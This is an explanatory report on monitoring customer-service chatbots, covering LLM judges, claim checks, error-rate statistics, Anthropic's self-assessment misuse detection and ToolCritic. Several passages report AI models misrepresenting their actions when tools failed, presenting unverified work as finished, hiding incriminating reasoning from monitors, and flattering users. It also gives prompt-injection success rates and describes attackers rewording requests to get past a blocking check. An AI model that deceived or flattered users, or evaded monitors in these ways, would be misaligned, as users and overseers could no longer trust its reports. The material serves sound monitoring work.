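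Even a favourable reading leaves a large margin of error. Suppose the judge was right in 60% of the disagreements, and both sides were right whenever they agreed. The judge would then be right on 90% of claims and the people on 85%. But a judge that is wrong on 10% of claims makes about as many mistakes as the chatbots it checks. The finding that gpt-5-thinking makes fewer errors than o3 is therefore more reliable than the figure of 4.5%, provided the judge was about equally accurate on both models.

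Inspecting only the disagreements also misses errors that neither side caught and claims that the judge never extracted. In a stronger test, a third person would review a random mix of agreements and disagreements without knowing who gave which verdict, and would search some whole replies for claims the judge had missed.

OpenAI describes a second claim check in more detail. The model o3 listed the factual claims relevant to each prompt, then copies of it looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. The prompts came from two public sets that ask for biographies or detailed explanations. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, but on the prompts representative of real conversations it made just under three times fewer. The two comparisons also used different judges, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Still,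 a gain on public questions may not be as large for an operator's own customers.

OpenAI still tested GPT-5.2 on representative prompts, using a judge with web access. By GPT-5.5, it was testing its models on conversations that users had flagged. In the method described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model answers conversations where users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures whether the new reply contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The card's section on these results doesn't describe the grader, and its text gives no error rates.

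Conversations of this kind are good for comparing models on difficult cases. They can't show how often ordinary replies are wrong, as OpenAI warns, and they leave out errors that users believed. An operator that copies the method should rerun the old version of its chatbot too. Some of the original errors will have happened by chance, so even an unchanged chatbot would avoid some of them the second time.

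By contrast, the version of GPT-6 Luna released on 29 October 2026 made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in OpenAI's safety report, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). It still made fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The update was meant to shorten replies, and did so by about 12% on a set of health questions. Shorter replies evidently don't guarantee fewer errors, even though they give a chatbot fewer chances to be wrong.

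### LLM judges with and without tools

An LLM judge without tools relies on the conversation, the written criteria and what it learned in training. That is often enough to notice that a reply doesn't answer the question, and the check usually takes seconds. Checking facts is harder. In JudgeBench, a 2024 test, judges choose between two answers, one of which is objectively correct. Several strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance.

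A judge can use search to find missing facts and run code to do calculations. In the earlier coat example, a judge that ran a short program to add 30 days to the delivery date would catch the miscounted deadline, as long as it had the right date and policy.

A judge also has to use its tools well. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares GPT-4o as a judge with and without web search and code execution. Access to the tools alone did not notably improve its verdicts on any of the datasets, under either of two sets of instructions. The researchers also built a framework to guide the model's tool use, but on short factual questions it raised agreement with the correct labels only minimally. They report that GPT-4o needed considerable guidance to use tools effectively in such tasks.

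GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, so this is weak evidence against giving tools to a judge built today. But OpenAI's test of its grader isn't evidence for tools either, because the GPT-5 card has no results for the same grader without web access. An operator can find out whether tools help the judge for its own chatbot by running it with and without them on the reference sample.

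Tools can also make a judge's verdict misleading, because a judge whose search fails may still report that it checked the claim. When OpenAI tested models with broken browsing tools for the GPT-5 card, it classed 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. These were deliberately difficult tests of models answering users, but OpenAI also used o3 for its claim check on public questions. In a similar test for the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to admit that its search was unavailable. The monitor's software should therefore record whether each search ran and what it returned, and mark the claim as unverifiable if the search returned nothing.

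Web pages can also contain instructions planted to mislead a model that reads them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against such attacks, estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. The scenarios involved coding, tool use and computer use, not grading, but a judge with web access faces the same kind of risk. Restricting the judge's search to the shop's own policy pages reduces that risk and prevents the judge from relying on another shop's policy.

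Some operators can give the judge the chatbot's written reasoning as well as its reply. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. But reading only the reasoning could miss problems. In some cases the model recognised in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable and planned to say so, but then presented unverified work as finished in its reply. A judge should therefore have both the reasoning and the reply where possible. The reasoning may still become less useful as models change, since OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in it.

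### Agreement among several answers

Another check is to ask the chatbot the same question several times and compare the answers. A detail the model made up often changes between attempts, while a fact it has learned well tends to stay the same. Semantic entropy, a method introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. In a simple version, the score is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If three of five answers give a refund period of 30 days, one gives 14 and one gives 60, the score is 0.95, compared with 0 if all five agree.

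The method needs no documents, so it is useful for questions that the knowledge base doesn't cover. But it multiplies the cost of each reply, and it is worst at detecting the errors that the chatbot makes most often, which reach the most customers. It can't detect an error that the chatbot repeats every time. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong refund period in 90% of its answers, and a customer has just received it. If the check generates four more answers, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four will repeat the error and the check will miss it. If the chatbot made that error in only 20% of its answers, the chance would be 0.2%.

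Comparing a reply with extra answers to the same question also raises false alarms when the question has many good answers, such as a request for gift ideas. If the chatbot can take actions, the extra answers have to come from a copy that can't, or the check might repeat an action such as cancelling a customer's order.

### Signals from users

Users often react to a bad reply by complaining, clicking a thumbs-down button, asking for a person, repeating the question or coming back the next day. These signals take little effort to collect and can reveal problems that no one wrote a check for. They come too late to stop the bad reply, but a repeated question can still prompt a correction in the same conversation.

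Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are bad, and customers repeat a question in 20 of the bad ones and 60 of the good ones. Flagging every conversation with a repeated question would give a recall of 40% and a precision of 25%. That is poor for a monitor used on its own, but reviewers who read the flagged conversations would find five times as many bad ones per hour as they would by reading at random.

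Users can only report the mistakes they notice. A customer who was wrongly promised 120 euros will probably write again when the money doesn't arrive, but one who was wrongly told she had no right to a refund may just leave. A shop that relied on complaints could therefore correct the mistakes that cost it money and miss those that cost its customers money. Complaints also produce false alarms, because people dislike some correct answers too, such as a justified refusal.

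Users' praise is even less reliable as a sign of quality. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. According to Infobae, OpenAI said that it had given a lot of weight to users' immediate ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, and that the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere replies. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured how common flattery was in a random sample of replies, a measure that doesn't depend on whether users enjoyed the flattery.

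### Matching checks to failures

Most operators will need several checks. To save money, they can run a cheap one on every reply and a more expensive one only on the replies the first has flagged. The whole system's recall then can't exceed that of the first check. If a classifier flags 80% of the bad replies and the judge flags 90% of those, the combined recall is 72%. Running both checks on every reply and accepting a flag from either would raise recall, but it would cost more and produce more false alarms.

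Checks for rare faults need particular caution, because even a small false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. OpenAI found very few fabricated facts in its tests of GPT-5.6, and says its judge for this fault has lower precision.

The table gives a starting point for each type of failure. The last column shows where a second check or a human reader would be most useful.

| Type of failure | Check to try first | What the check needs | What it can still miss |
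|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot announces a refund that nobody has issued | Fixed rule | Payment records | Promises in unexpected wording |
| It takes a forbidden action or skips a required one | Fixed rule | A record of its actions | Cases that the rule's author didn't foresee |
| The conversation contains insults, threats or signs of danger | Trained classifier | Labelled examples | New wording, and hints spread across messages |
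| The reply adds details that are not in the documents | Comparison with retrieved documents | The passages that the chatbot used | Outdated or irrelevant passages |
| A long reply contains a false statement | Claim check | Policies, customer records or web pages | Omissions, and claims the monitor fails to extract |
| A date or amount is wrong | LLM judge that can run code | The correct dates, prices and policy | Errors in those records |
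| The reply is unhelpful or flatters the user | LLM judge without tools | The whole conversation and a rubric | Facts that the conversation doesn't contain |
| The chatbot makes up an answer that no document covers | Agreement among several answers | Several answers to the same question | An error that it repeats every time |
| The customer's problem remains unsolved | Signals from users | A way to link a customer's conversations | Customers who give up or believe a false answer |

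## Testing the monitor against human judgement

After choosing its checks, an operator still has to find out how well they work on its own conversations. The usual test is to run the monitor on the reference sample without the human labels, then compare its flags with those labels.

### Running the test

The operator first divides the reference sample in two. Engineers use one part to adjust a judge's instructions or a classifier's threshold, and use the other only to test the result once they have finished. If they tested the judge on the conversations they had used to adjust it, they could keep rewording its instructions until it got those particular cases right, and its recall would look better than it is.

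Recall, precision and the false-positive rate each need a confidence interval, because another sample would give different figures. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 40 of 50 bad conversations and wrongly flags 50 of 950 good ones. Its recall is 80%, but with so few bad conversations the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 89%. Its precision is 44%, with an interval of 35% to 55%. The interval for the false-positive rate is much narrower, at 4.0% to 6.9%, because the sample contains so many good conversations. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, the operator would need about 250 bad conversations. If 5% of conversations are bad, people would have to read about 5,000 to find them.

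An operator can avoid much of the reading needed to find bad conversations by adding some from complaints or earlier reviews to the test sample. The recall estimate then stays roughly right only if the added cases resemble the bad conversations the monitor will process in use, and complaints mostly contain errors that customers noticed. The measured precision no longer applies to live conversations, because a larger share of the sample is bad. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a precision of 94% on a sample that is half bad, but 46% on live conversations if 5% of them are bad.

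An LLM judge may also give different verdicts on the same conversation from one run to the next, so the operator should run the test several times and count how many verdicts change. The operator should repeat the whole test when the provider updates the model behind the judge. Human labellers disagree with each other too, so the judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them perfectly. The alternative annotator test, introduced in 2025, leaves out one human labeller at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining labellers about as well as that person did.

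A measured false-positive rate of zero should be reported with a confidence interval, as should a sample with no failures. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tested a classifier designed to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it caught 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms. If the test had included 300 harmless queries, the true false-positive rate could still have been as high as 1%. Anthropic also trained and tested the classifier on synthetic prompts from a single list, so the result is weak evidence about real users, who may phrase their questions differently.

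### When bad replies are rare

As bad conversations become rarer, a larger share of a monitor's flags are wrong. The table shows how quickly that share grows when a monitor with 94% recall and a 1% false-positive rate checks 10,000 conversations.

| Share that are bad | Bad conversations | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 470 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 100 | 94 | 99 | 49% |
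| 0.1% | 10 | 9.4 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. In the last row, bad conversations are about as rare as OpenAI estimates messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania to be.

Raw agreement with human reviewers is misleading when bad replies are rare. If 0.1% of replies are bad, this monitor agrees with the reviewers on 99.0% of replies, but a monitor that never flags anything agrees on 99.9%. Cohen's kappa for the second monitor would be 0, but so would its recall, which is easier to explain.

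When a fault is rare, cutting false alarms improves precision far more than catching the last few bad conversations. If 0.1% of conversations are bad and the monitor has a 1% false-positive rate, raising recall from 94% to 100% increases precision only from 8.6% to 9.1%. Keeping recall at 94% and lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% increases precision to 48%. However, using a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms would usually lower recall somewhat.

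A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Someone who reads the 109 flagged conversations in the third row will find about nine bad ones, and would need to read more than 9,000 conversations at random to find as many. That may be well worth the time if the monitor is looking for signs that a user is in danger, but probably isn't if it is looking for a slightly wrong tone.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic checked for misuse after contractors had used its models without the usual filters against biological weapons. The company had the model Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine for every million chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to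 provoke harmful replies. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmful and legitimate purposes.

The scan let a few people review an enormous log. However, the staff read only transcripts the scan had flagged, including the 30 chosen at random, so their review can't show how much the scan missed.

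### Working out the true rate from the flags

The share of conversations that a monitor flags differs from the share that are bad, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. An operator that knows the monitor's recall and false-positive rate can correct for both. The flagged conversations consist of the bad ones that the monitor catches and the good ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

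Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Statisticians usually write the formula with specificity, the share of good conversations that the monitor leaves unflagged. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, so the result is the same:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a monitor with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 8.75% of conversations, the true rate of bad conversations is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. The uncorrected figure is 75% too high. This monitor flags too many conversations when fewer than 20% are bad and too few when more than 20% are.

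Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add an interval that allows for errors in the estimated recall and specificity. They simulated a judge that catches 70% of incorrect replies and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. In each of 10,000 runs, the judge graded 1,000 replies, and people labelled 200 others. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

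The correction can still be badly wrong, because it divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which may be close to zero. This difference, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags good and bad conversations equally often. With a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%, J is only 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the corrected rate of bad conversations by ten percentage points.

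The rate of rare faults is hard to estimate even with a good monitor. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are bad, recall is 94%, and the operator believes the false-positive rate is 1.0% when it is really 1.2%. The formula will give an estimate of 0.3%, three times the true rate. If the operator's figure for the false-positive rate is too high instead, the estimate can be negative.

It is a serious mistake to keep using the monitor's old error rates after the chatbot has changed. Imagine that an update cuts a chatbot's bad replies from 5% to 3%, but also changes its writing style in a way that raises the monitor's false-positive rate from 5% to 8%. If recall stays at 80%, the monitor will flag 10.2% of conversations. An operator who corrects this figure with the old error rates will estimate that 6.9% of replies are bad and wrongly conclude that the update made the chatbot worse.

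*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. LLM judges graded two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with known answers. When both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, one comparison gave a confidently negative difference although the true difference was positive. In simulations where one model was five percentage points more accurate, and J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave a worse comparison than the judge's raw scores.

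Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with an interval, and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. If the difference clearly isn't zero, the models can't share a correction. If it could be zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. An operator would therefore have to label some replies from each new version of the chatbot before comparing it with the last one.

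### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

An operator that needs human labels anyway could skip the monitor and estimate the rate of bad replies from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a monitor must be for its corrected estimate to be more precise than an estimate from human labels alone, assuming the same number of human labels and unlimited machine labels. The monitor needs recall and specificity of about 85% each if half of all replies are bad, about 96% if 5% are bad, and about 99% if 1% are bad.

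This condition is hard to meet when a chatbot is mostly right. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of tasks. Both tests measure how well a judge picks the better of two replies, so an operator that uses a judge to find false statements would need to run its own test of that judge.

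Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. People label a random sample of live conversations, and the monitor scores both the sample and the full log. A version called PPI++ starts from the rate that people found and adjusts it if the sample was unusual:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate in full log − flagged rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the monitor's flags follow people's labels. Say people call 6% of the sample bad, and the monitor flags 10% of the sample but only 8.75% of the full log. The sample evidently contained a higher share of suspicious conversations than the full log, so 6% is probably too high. With a λ of 0.45, the estimate becomes 6% − 0.45 × (10% − 8.75%), or about 5.4%. If the monitor were useless, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would stay close to the human rate of 6%.

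The table compares the methods for a large log in which 5% of conversations are bad. People label 500 randomly chosen conversations, and the monitor has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

| Method | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 1.9 percentage points |
| Correction formula | ± 2.7 percentage points |
| PPI++ | ± 1.6 percentage points |

The correction formula does worse than ignoring the monitor. PPI++ does as well as human labelling alone would with about 750 conversations, so the monitor saves about a third of the labelling here. This saving is useful, but the monitor is far from a replacement for human readers. Fiedler also found that PPI++ was steadier than the correction formula when the judge was poor.

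PPI++ has its own weakness, because the labelled sample has to come from the traffic it describes. Suppose the operator labels a sample in January, when 5% of conversations are bad, and by June 10% are. The monitor flags 8.75% of conversations in January, which is 3.75 percentage points too many, and 12.5% in June. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference subtracts January's gap from June's flag rate and gives 8.75%, which is below the true 10%. The correction formula gives exactly 10%, as long as the monitor's recall and specificity haven't changed.

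Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason, while Fiedler's results favour PPI++. Lee and Fiedler differ mainly because they are concerned with different kinds of change. Old labels can still give a good correction if customers run into the same faults more often, but if the chatbot starts making a different kind of mistake, the monitor's recall may change too, and only new labels will reveal it. PPI++ is the better choice for an operator that can label a fresh random sample each month. Between samples, the correction formula can give a rough idea of the trend, provided nobody has changed the chatbot or the monitor.

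### Preferences for length, position and style

LLM judges sometimes prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, measured several of these preferences. In one test, judges chose between an answer and a version that had been rephrased to make it longer without adding information. The versions of Claude and GPT-3.5 available at the time preferred the longer one more than 90% of the time.

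They also showed each judge the same two answers in both orders. A judge with no preference for position would pick the same answer both times, but GPT-4, the most consistent judge they tested, did so in only about two thirds of cases. The other judges often favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4 and Claude also rated their own answers more highly, though the researchers considered this evidence too limited to be conclusive.

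These judges are now several generations old, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. Later research has found a systematic preference for position in other models too. It is worth testing current judges for these possible faults, whatever their size.

A reply's position matters only when a judge compares two replies, for example from an old and a new version of a chatbot. The standard remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if it picks the same reply both times. This works well but doubles the cost of judging and leaves some pairs undecided. With a judge as inconsistent as GPT-4 was in 2023, 300 pairs would yield about 200 verdicts.

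Length can also distort the verdicts of a monitor that grades one reply at a time. A judge that favours detail may miss a false refund promise in a long, well-organised reply and flag a short, correct one. The operator can check for this by splitting the reference sample into short and long replies and calculating recall and the false-positive rate for each. It can also pad 100 replies with empty sentences and count how many verdicts change. AlpacaEval, the test that Lee and colleagues used, has a version that adjusts its win rates for differences in length.

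Written criteria and a correct reference answer give the judge something other than style to go by, but they don't remove every preference. A survey of LLM judges tested common remedies and found that many were not fully effective, though swapping the order of the answers and taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts did reduce bias.

Taking a majority vote among judges reduces errors only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of replies, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three misjudge the same 8% of replies, the majority is still wrong on about 8%. Asking one judge three times can cancel out chance variation but won't remove a fixed preference.

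### Errors that the judge and the chatbot share

A judge is most likely to miss a false reply when it would have given the same answer itself. The judge and the chatbot may have learned the same error in training, or they may consult the same outdated policy. Companies often use related models for both jobs. In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic describes using its own models to grade Claude's replies in safety tests, with human review as an additional check.

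The obvious remedy is to use a judge from another company. Fiedler's results provide a small test of this, because one of the models he graded, Gemma 3, belongs to the same family as one of his judges, Gemma 4. The other judge, Mistral Large, is unrelated to both models it graded. The table gives Youden's J for each pairing of judge and graded model. A higher J means the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

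| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, Gemma 4 was much worse at grading its relative, Gemma 3, than at grading Qwen 2.5. In maths, it graded the two models about equally well. Mistral Large had nearly the same difficulty with Gemma 3 in biology, which suggests that Gemma 3's wrong answers there were hard for any judge to recognise, rather than that Gemma 4 misses errors made by its own family. Gemma 3 may have failed mostly on biology questions that the judges couldn't answer either.

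Mistral Large also scored lower than Gemma 4 in all four comparisons, so choosing the unrelated judge would have reduced accuracy without solving the problem. On Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral Large's results were compatible with a J of 0, so its verdicts may have carried no information about whether the answers were correct. Two subjects and two graded models are too few to settle the question for customer service, and other pairs of models may share more errors. But a judge isn't necessarily independent just because another company made it.

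It is safer to test each candidate judge on mistakes the chatbot has made, including plausible-sounding ones. If the judge catches a much smaller share of these than of mistakes collected from other chatbots, it probably makes some of the same errors as the chatbot. Giving the judge the current policy or the customer's records is likely to help more than changing the model, because the judge no longer has to rely on what it learned in training.

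### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has Claude grade the conversation it has just had, which is the extreme case of using a related model as the monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system looks for misuse, such as requests for help with fraud or cyberattacks. The system doesn't check whether Claude's answers are correct.

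After each reply, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether a request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, then gives a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see the assessment. Business Today reports that the system has run on a large share of Claude's traffic since June 2026 and flags conversations without blocking them.

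The main attraction of self-assessment is that it takes less computing than a separate classifier, which has to process the whole conversation again, while Claude can reuse calculations it has already stored. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model, while some separate checks take up almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

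On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. All three figures were measured against that classifier, a stronger language model with written instructions, so the 78% would be the system's true recall only if the classifier made no mistakes.

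Suppose a log contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and the more expensive classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624. If it also misses the 200 that the classifier missed, its true recall is 62%. If it catches all 200, its recall is 82%, and the test wrongly counts those 200 flags as false positives. Comparing the two systems can't show which is closer to the truth, because conversations that both miss count as harmless.

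Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case described by 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US centre for missing and exploited children. These cases show that the system is useful, but they don't show what share of all misuse it catches.

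Claude's training gives some reason to expect that it would miss the same kinds of harm as a similar model used to check it. Claude learned to write assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a second stage of training, part of its score depended on how closely its priority ratings matched that model's. If Mythos Preview doesn't recognise a kind of harm, Claude's training would not have covered it, and a similar model used to check Claude's assessments would probably miss it too.

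The same caution applies to the finding that larger models assess themselves better. Across four sizes of model, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, with false positives held at 1%. Larger models probably understand harmful requests better, but part of the rise could come from their verdicts becoming more similar to a large classifier's. An experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data is better evidence of understanding. Recall for the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or more.

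In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a prompt that gets Claude to help with something harmful may then mislead its self-assessment too. A small separate classifier understands less, but the prompt hasn't already misled it. He expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed rules that no model can override.

Anthropic could test this objection with data it already collects, since each assessment records whether Claude refused. A refusal means Claude had already noticed something wrong, so those conversations should be easy to flag. If half of the harmful conversations ended in a refusal and self-assessment caught 95% of those, an overall recall of 78% would mean it caught only 61% of those where Claude complied. The 61% matters more, because Claude may have done harm in those conversations.

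According to 凤凰网, using the system as an inline check to block flagged requests lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers can tell which message triggered the block and reword it. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment where users can't see it and groups the day's flags by organisation every night. It sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team.

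Grouping flags by account also helps when misuse is rare. If the false-positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, an innocent account that has ten conversations a day would collect three or more flags in a day only about once in 9,000 days. But errors often won't be independent. A crime novelist who asks about poisons all week could trigger the same false alarm each time, making the account look increasingly suspicious.

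## Turning a flag into a better reply

Anthropic sends its self-assessment flags to a safety team because blocking flagged requests did little to stop attackers. The operator of a customer chatbot usually has more options. It can change the flagged reply, bring in a person or prevent the next mistake. The best choice depends on how often the monitor is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

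### What can follow a flag

An inline check can withhold a draft. The user then sees an error message and will often reword the question, which gives the chatbot another chance to make the same mistake. Withholding makes the most sense when almost any answer would be dangerous.

Usually the software sends something in place of the draft. It can ask the chatbot for a revision, which gives the user a real answer after a few seconds, but the second draft may be wrong too. A prewritten answer is safer because someone has already checked it. For the broken headphones, it could read: "I can't approve refunds myself. I've passed your request to Finance." The software must then pass the request to Finance, or this answer is false as well.

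Handing the conversation to a person suits problems the chatbot can't solve, as long as staff can see the earlier messages and the reason for the flag. Staff time limits how often an operator can do this. If a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a day and the monitor flags 90 of every 1,000, staff would receive 4,500 a day and need 375 hours to spend five minutes on each. A coaching chatbot can also pause the conversation until a person has read it.

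Alerts and repairs both leave the flagged reply unchanged. An alert notifies someone outside the conversation, such as a parent or the operator's safety team, that a user may be in danger. A repair changes the knowledge base, the model or the prompt (here, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives with every conversation), which affects every later customer. If 40 customers a week ask about a policy that a help page gets wrong, and the repair takes a month, the chatbot will give about 170 wrong answers before the repair is done.

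| Response | Cost of a false flag | Cost of a missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the reply | The user gets no answer to a proper question | Dangerous advice reaches the user |
| Ask for a revision | The user waits, and the revision may spoil a correct reply | The user reads an error that a second draft might have fixed |
| Send a fixed answer | A vague text replaces a useful reply | The customer relies on a false promise |
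| Hand over to a person | The customer queues, and staff lose time | The customer stays with a chatbot that can't help |
| Alert someone | The alert frightens a family or exposes a private conversation | Nobody comes to help a person in danger |
| Repair the chatbot | A correct page or instruction becomes wrong for everyone | The chatbot repeats the error to later customers |

### Choosing a threshold by cost

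Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 drafts about refunds, of which 50 contain a false promise, and the shop has to choose the threshold for flagging. Staff check every flagged draft and correct it if necessary, which costs 4 euros per draft. A false promise that gets through costs the shop 60 euros on average. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Bad drafts flagged | Good drafts flagged | Cost of checking | Cost of missed promises | Total |
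|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 10 | €140 | €1,500 | €1,640 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 50 | €360 | €600 | €960 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 150 | €784 | €240 | €1,024 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 400 | €1,796 | €60 | €1,856 |

Without a monitor, the 50 false promises would cost 3,000 euros, which is more than the total cost at any threshold in the table. A threshold of 0.7 costs the least, although more than half of its flags are wrong. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch six more false promises and save 360 euros, but staff would have to check 106 more drafts, which would cost 424 euros.

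A draft is worth checking if the chance that it is bad, multiplied by the cost of missing a bad draft, exceeds the cost of the check. Here a check costs 4 euros and a missed promise costs 60, so the chance must be above 4/60, or 6.7%. If a missed promise cost 200 euros, the limit would fall to 2% and the cheapest threshold in the table would be 0.5. The shop could also use two thresholds, for instance sending drafts that score above 0.9 to staff and having the chatbot revise those between 0.5 and 0.9.

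The threshold depends on whose losses the shop counts. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may lose 120 euros while the shop loses nothing, so a shop that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for such refusals too high. Harm is even harder to estimate when the monitor is meant to detect users in danger. But any threshold implies some trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, even if the operator has never written it down.

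### Automatic revision with ToolCritic

Revision is attractive because it needs no staff. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe ToolCritic, a separate, smaller language model that checks every draft for errors in how the chatbot uses its tools. If it finds one, it writes a short diagnosis of what to correct, and the chatbot revises the draft once before the user sees it.

It looks for eight types of error:

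- the chatbot calls the wrong tool, such as a flight search for a bus journey
- it calls a tool before the user has given all the necessary details
- it gets a required detail wrong, such as the city of departure
- it gets an optional detail wrong, leaves it out or adds one nobody asked for
- it says it has done something without calling the tool
- it has all the details but delays calling the tool
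- it makes up information that it should have got from a tool
- it calls the right tool but contradicts the result

The refund promise for the headphones belongs to the fifth type. In an example from the paper, a user asks for an alarm at 6.30 pm, and the chatbot says it has set one when it hasn't. ToolCritic flags the missing call to the alarm tool. The chatbot then makes the call and can truthfully confirm the alarm. The shop's chatbot can't issue refunds, so it could only withdraw its promise.

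The researchers built ToolCritic's training data from correct conversations in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, in which an assistant does tasks such as booking buses. They wrote five to seven examples of each type of error by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used these examples to insert one error into each of 2,400 other conversations, 300 for each type, and wrote an explanation of each error. The researchers added 2,400 conversations without errors and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on most of the combined set.

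They inspected ten of the altered conversations for each type of error and rewrote the instructions if more than one didn't match the definition. They conclude that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, but finding one wrong label in a sample of ten is compatible with a true error rate of almost 40%.

ToolCritic had a recall of about 90% and a precision of about 80% on altered conversations held out for testing. Hamad and colleagues then tested it on mistakes that three larger models made on their own. They compared four conditions: no correction, self-correction, a general description of the error, and ToolCritic's full diagnosis. In self-correction, the chatbot reviews its own draft, as some customer-support agents do. A conversation counted as a success if the chatbot made every necessary tool call and took no unnecessary action, such as an extra booking.

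| Chatbot | No correction | Self-correction | General description | Full diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 27.9% |

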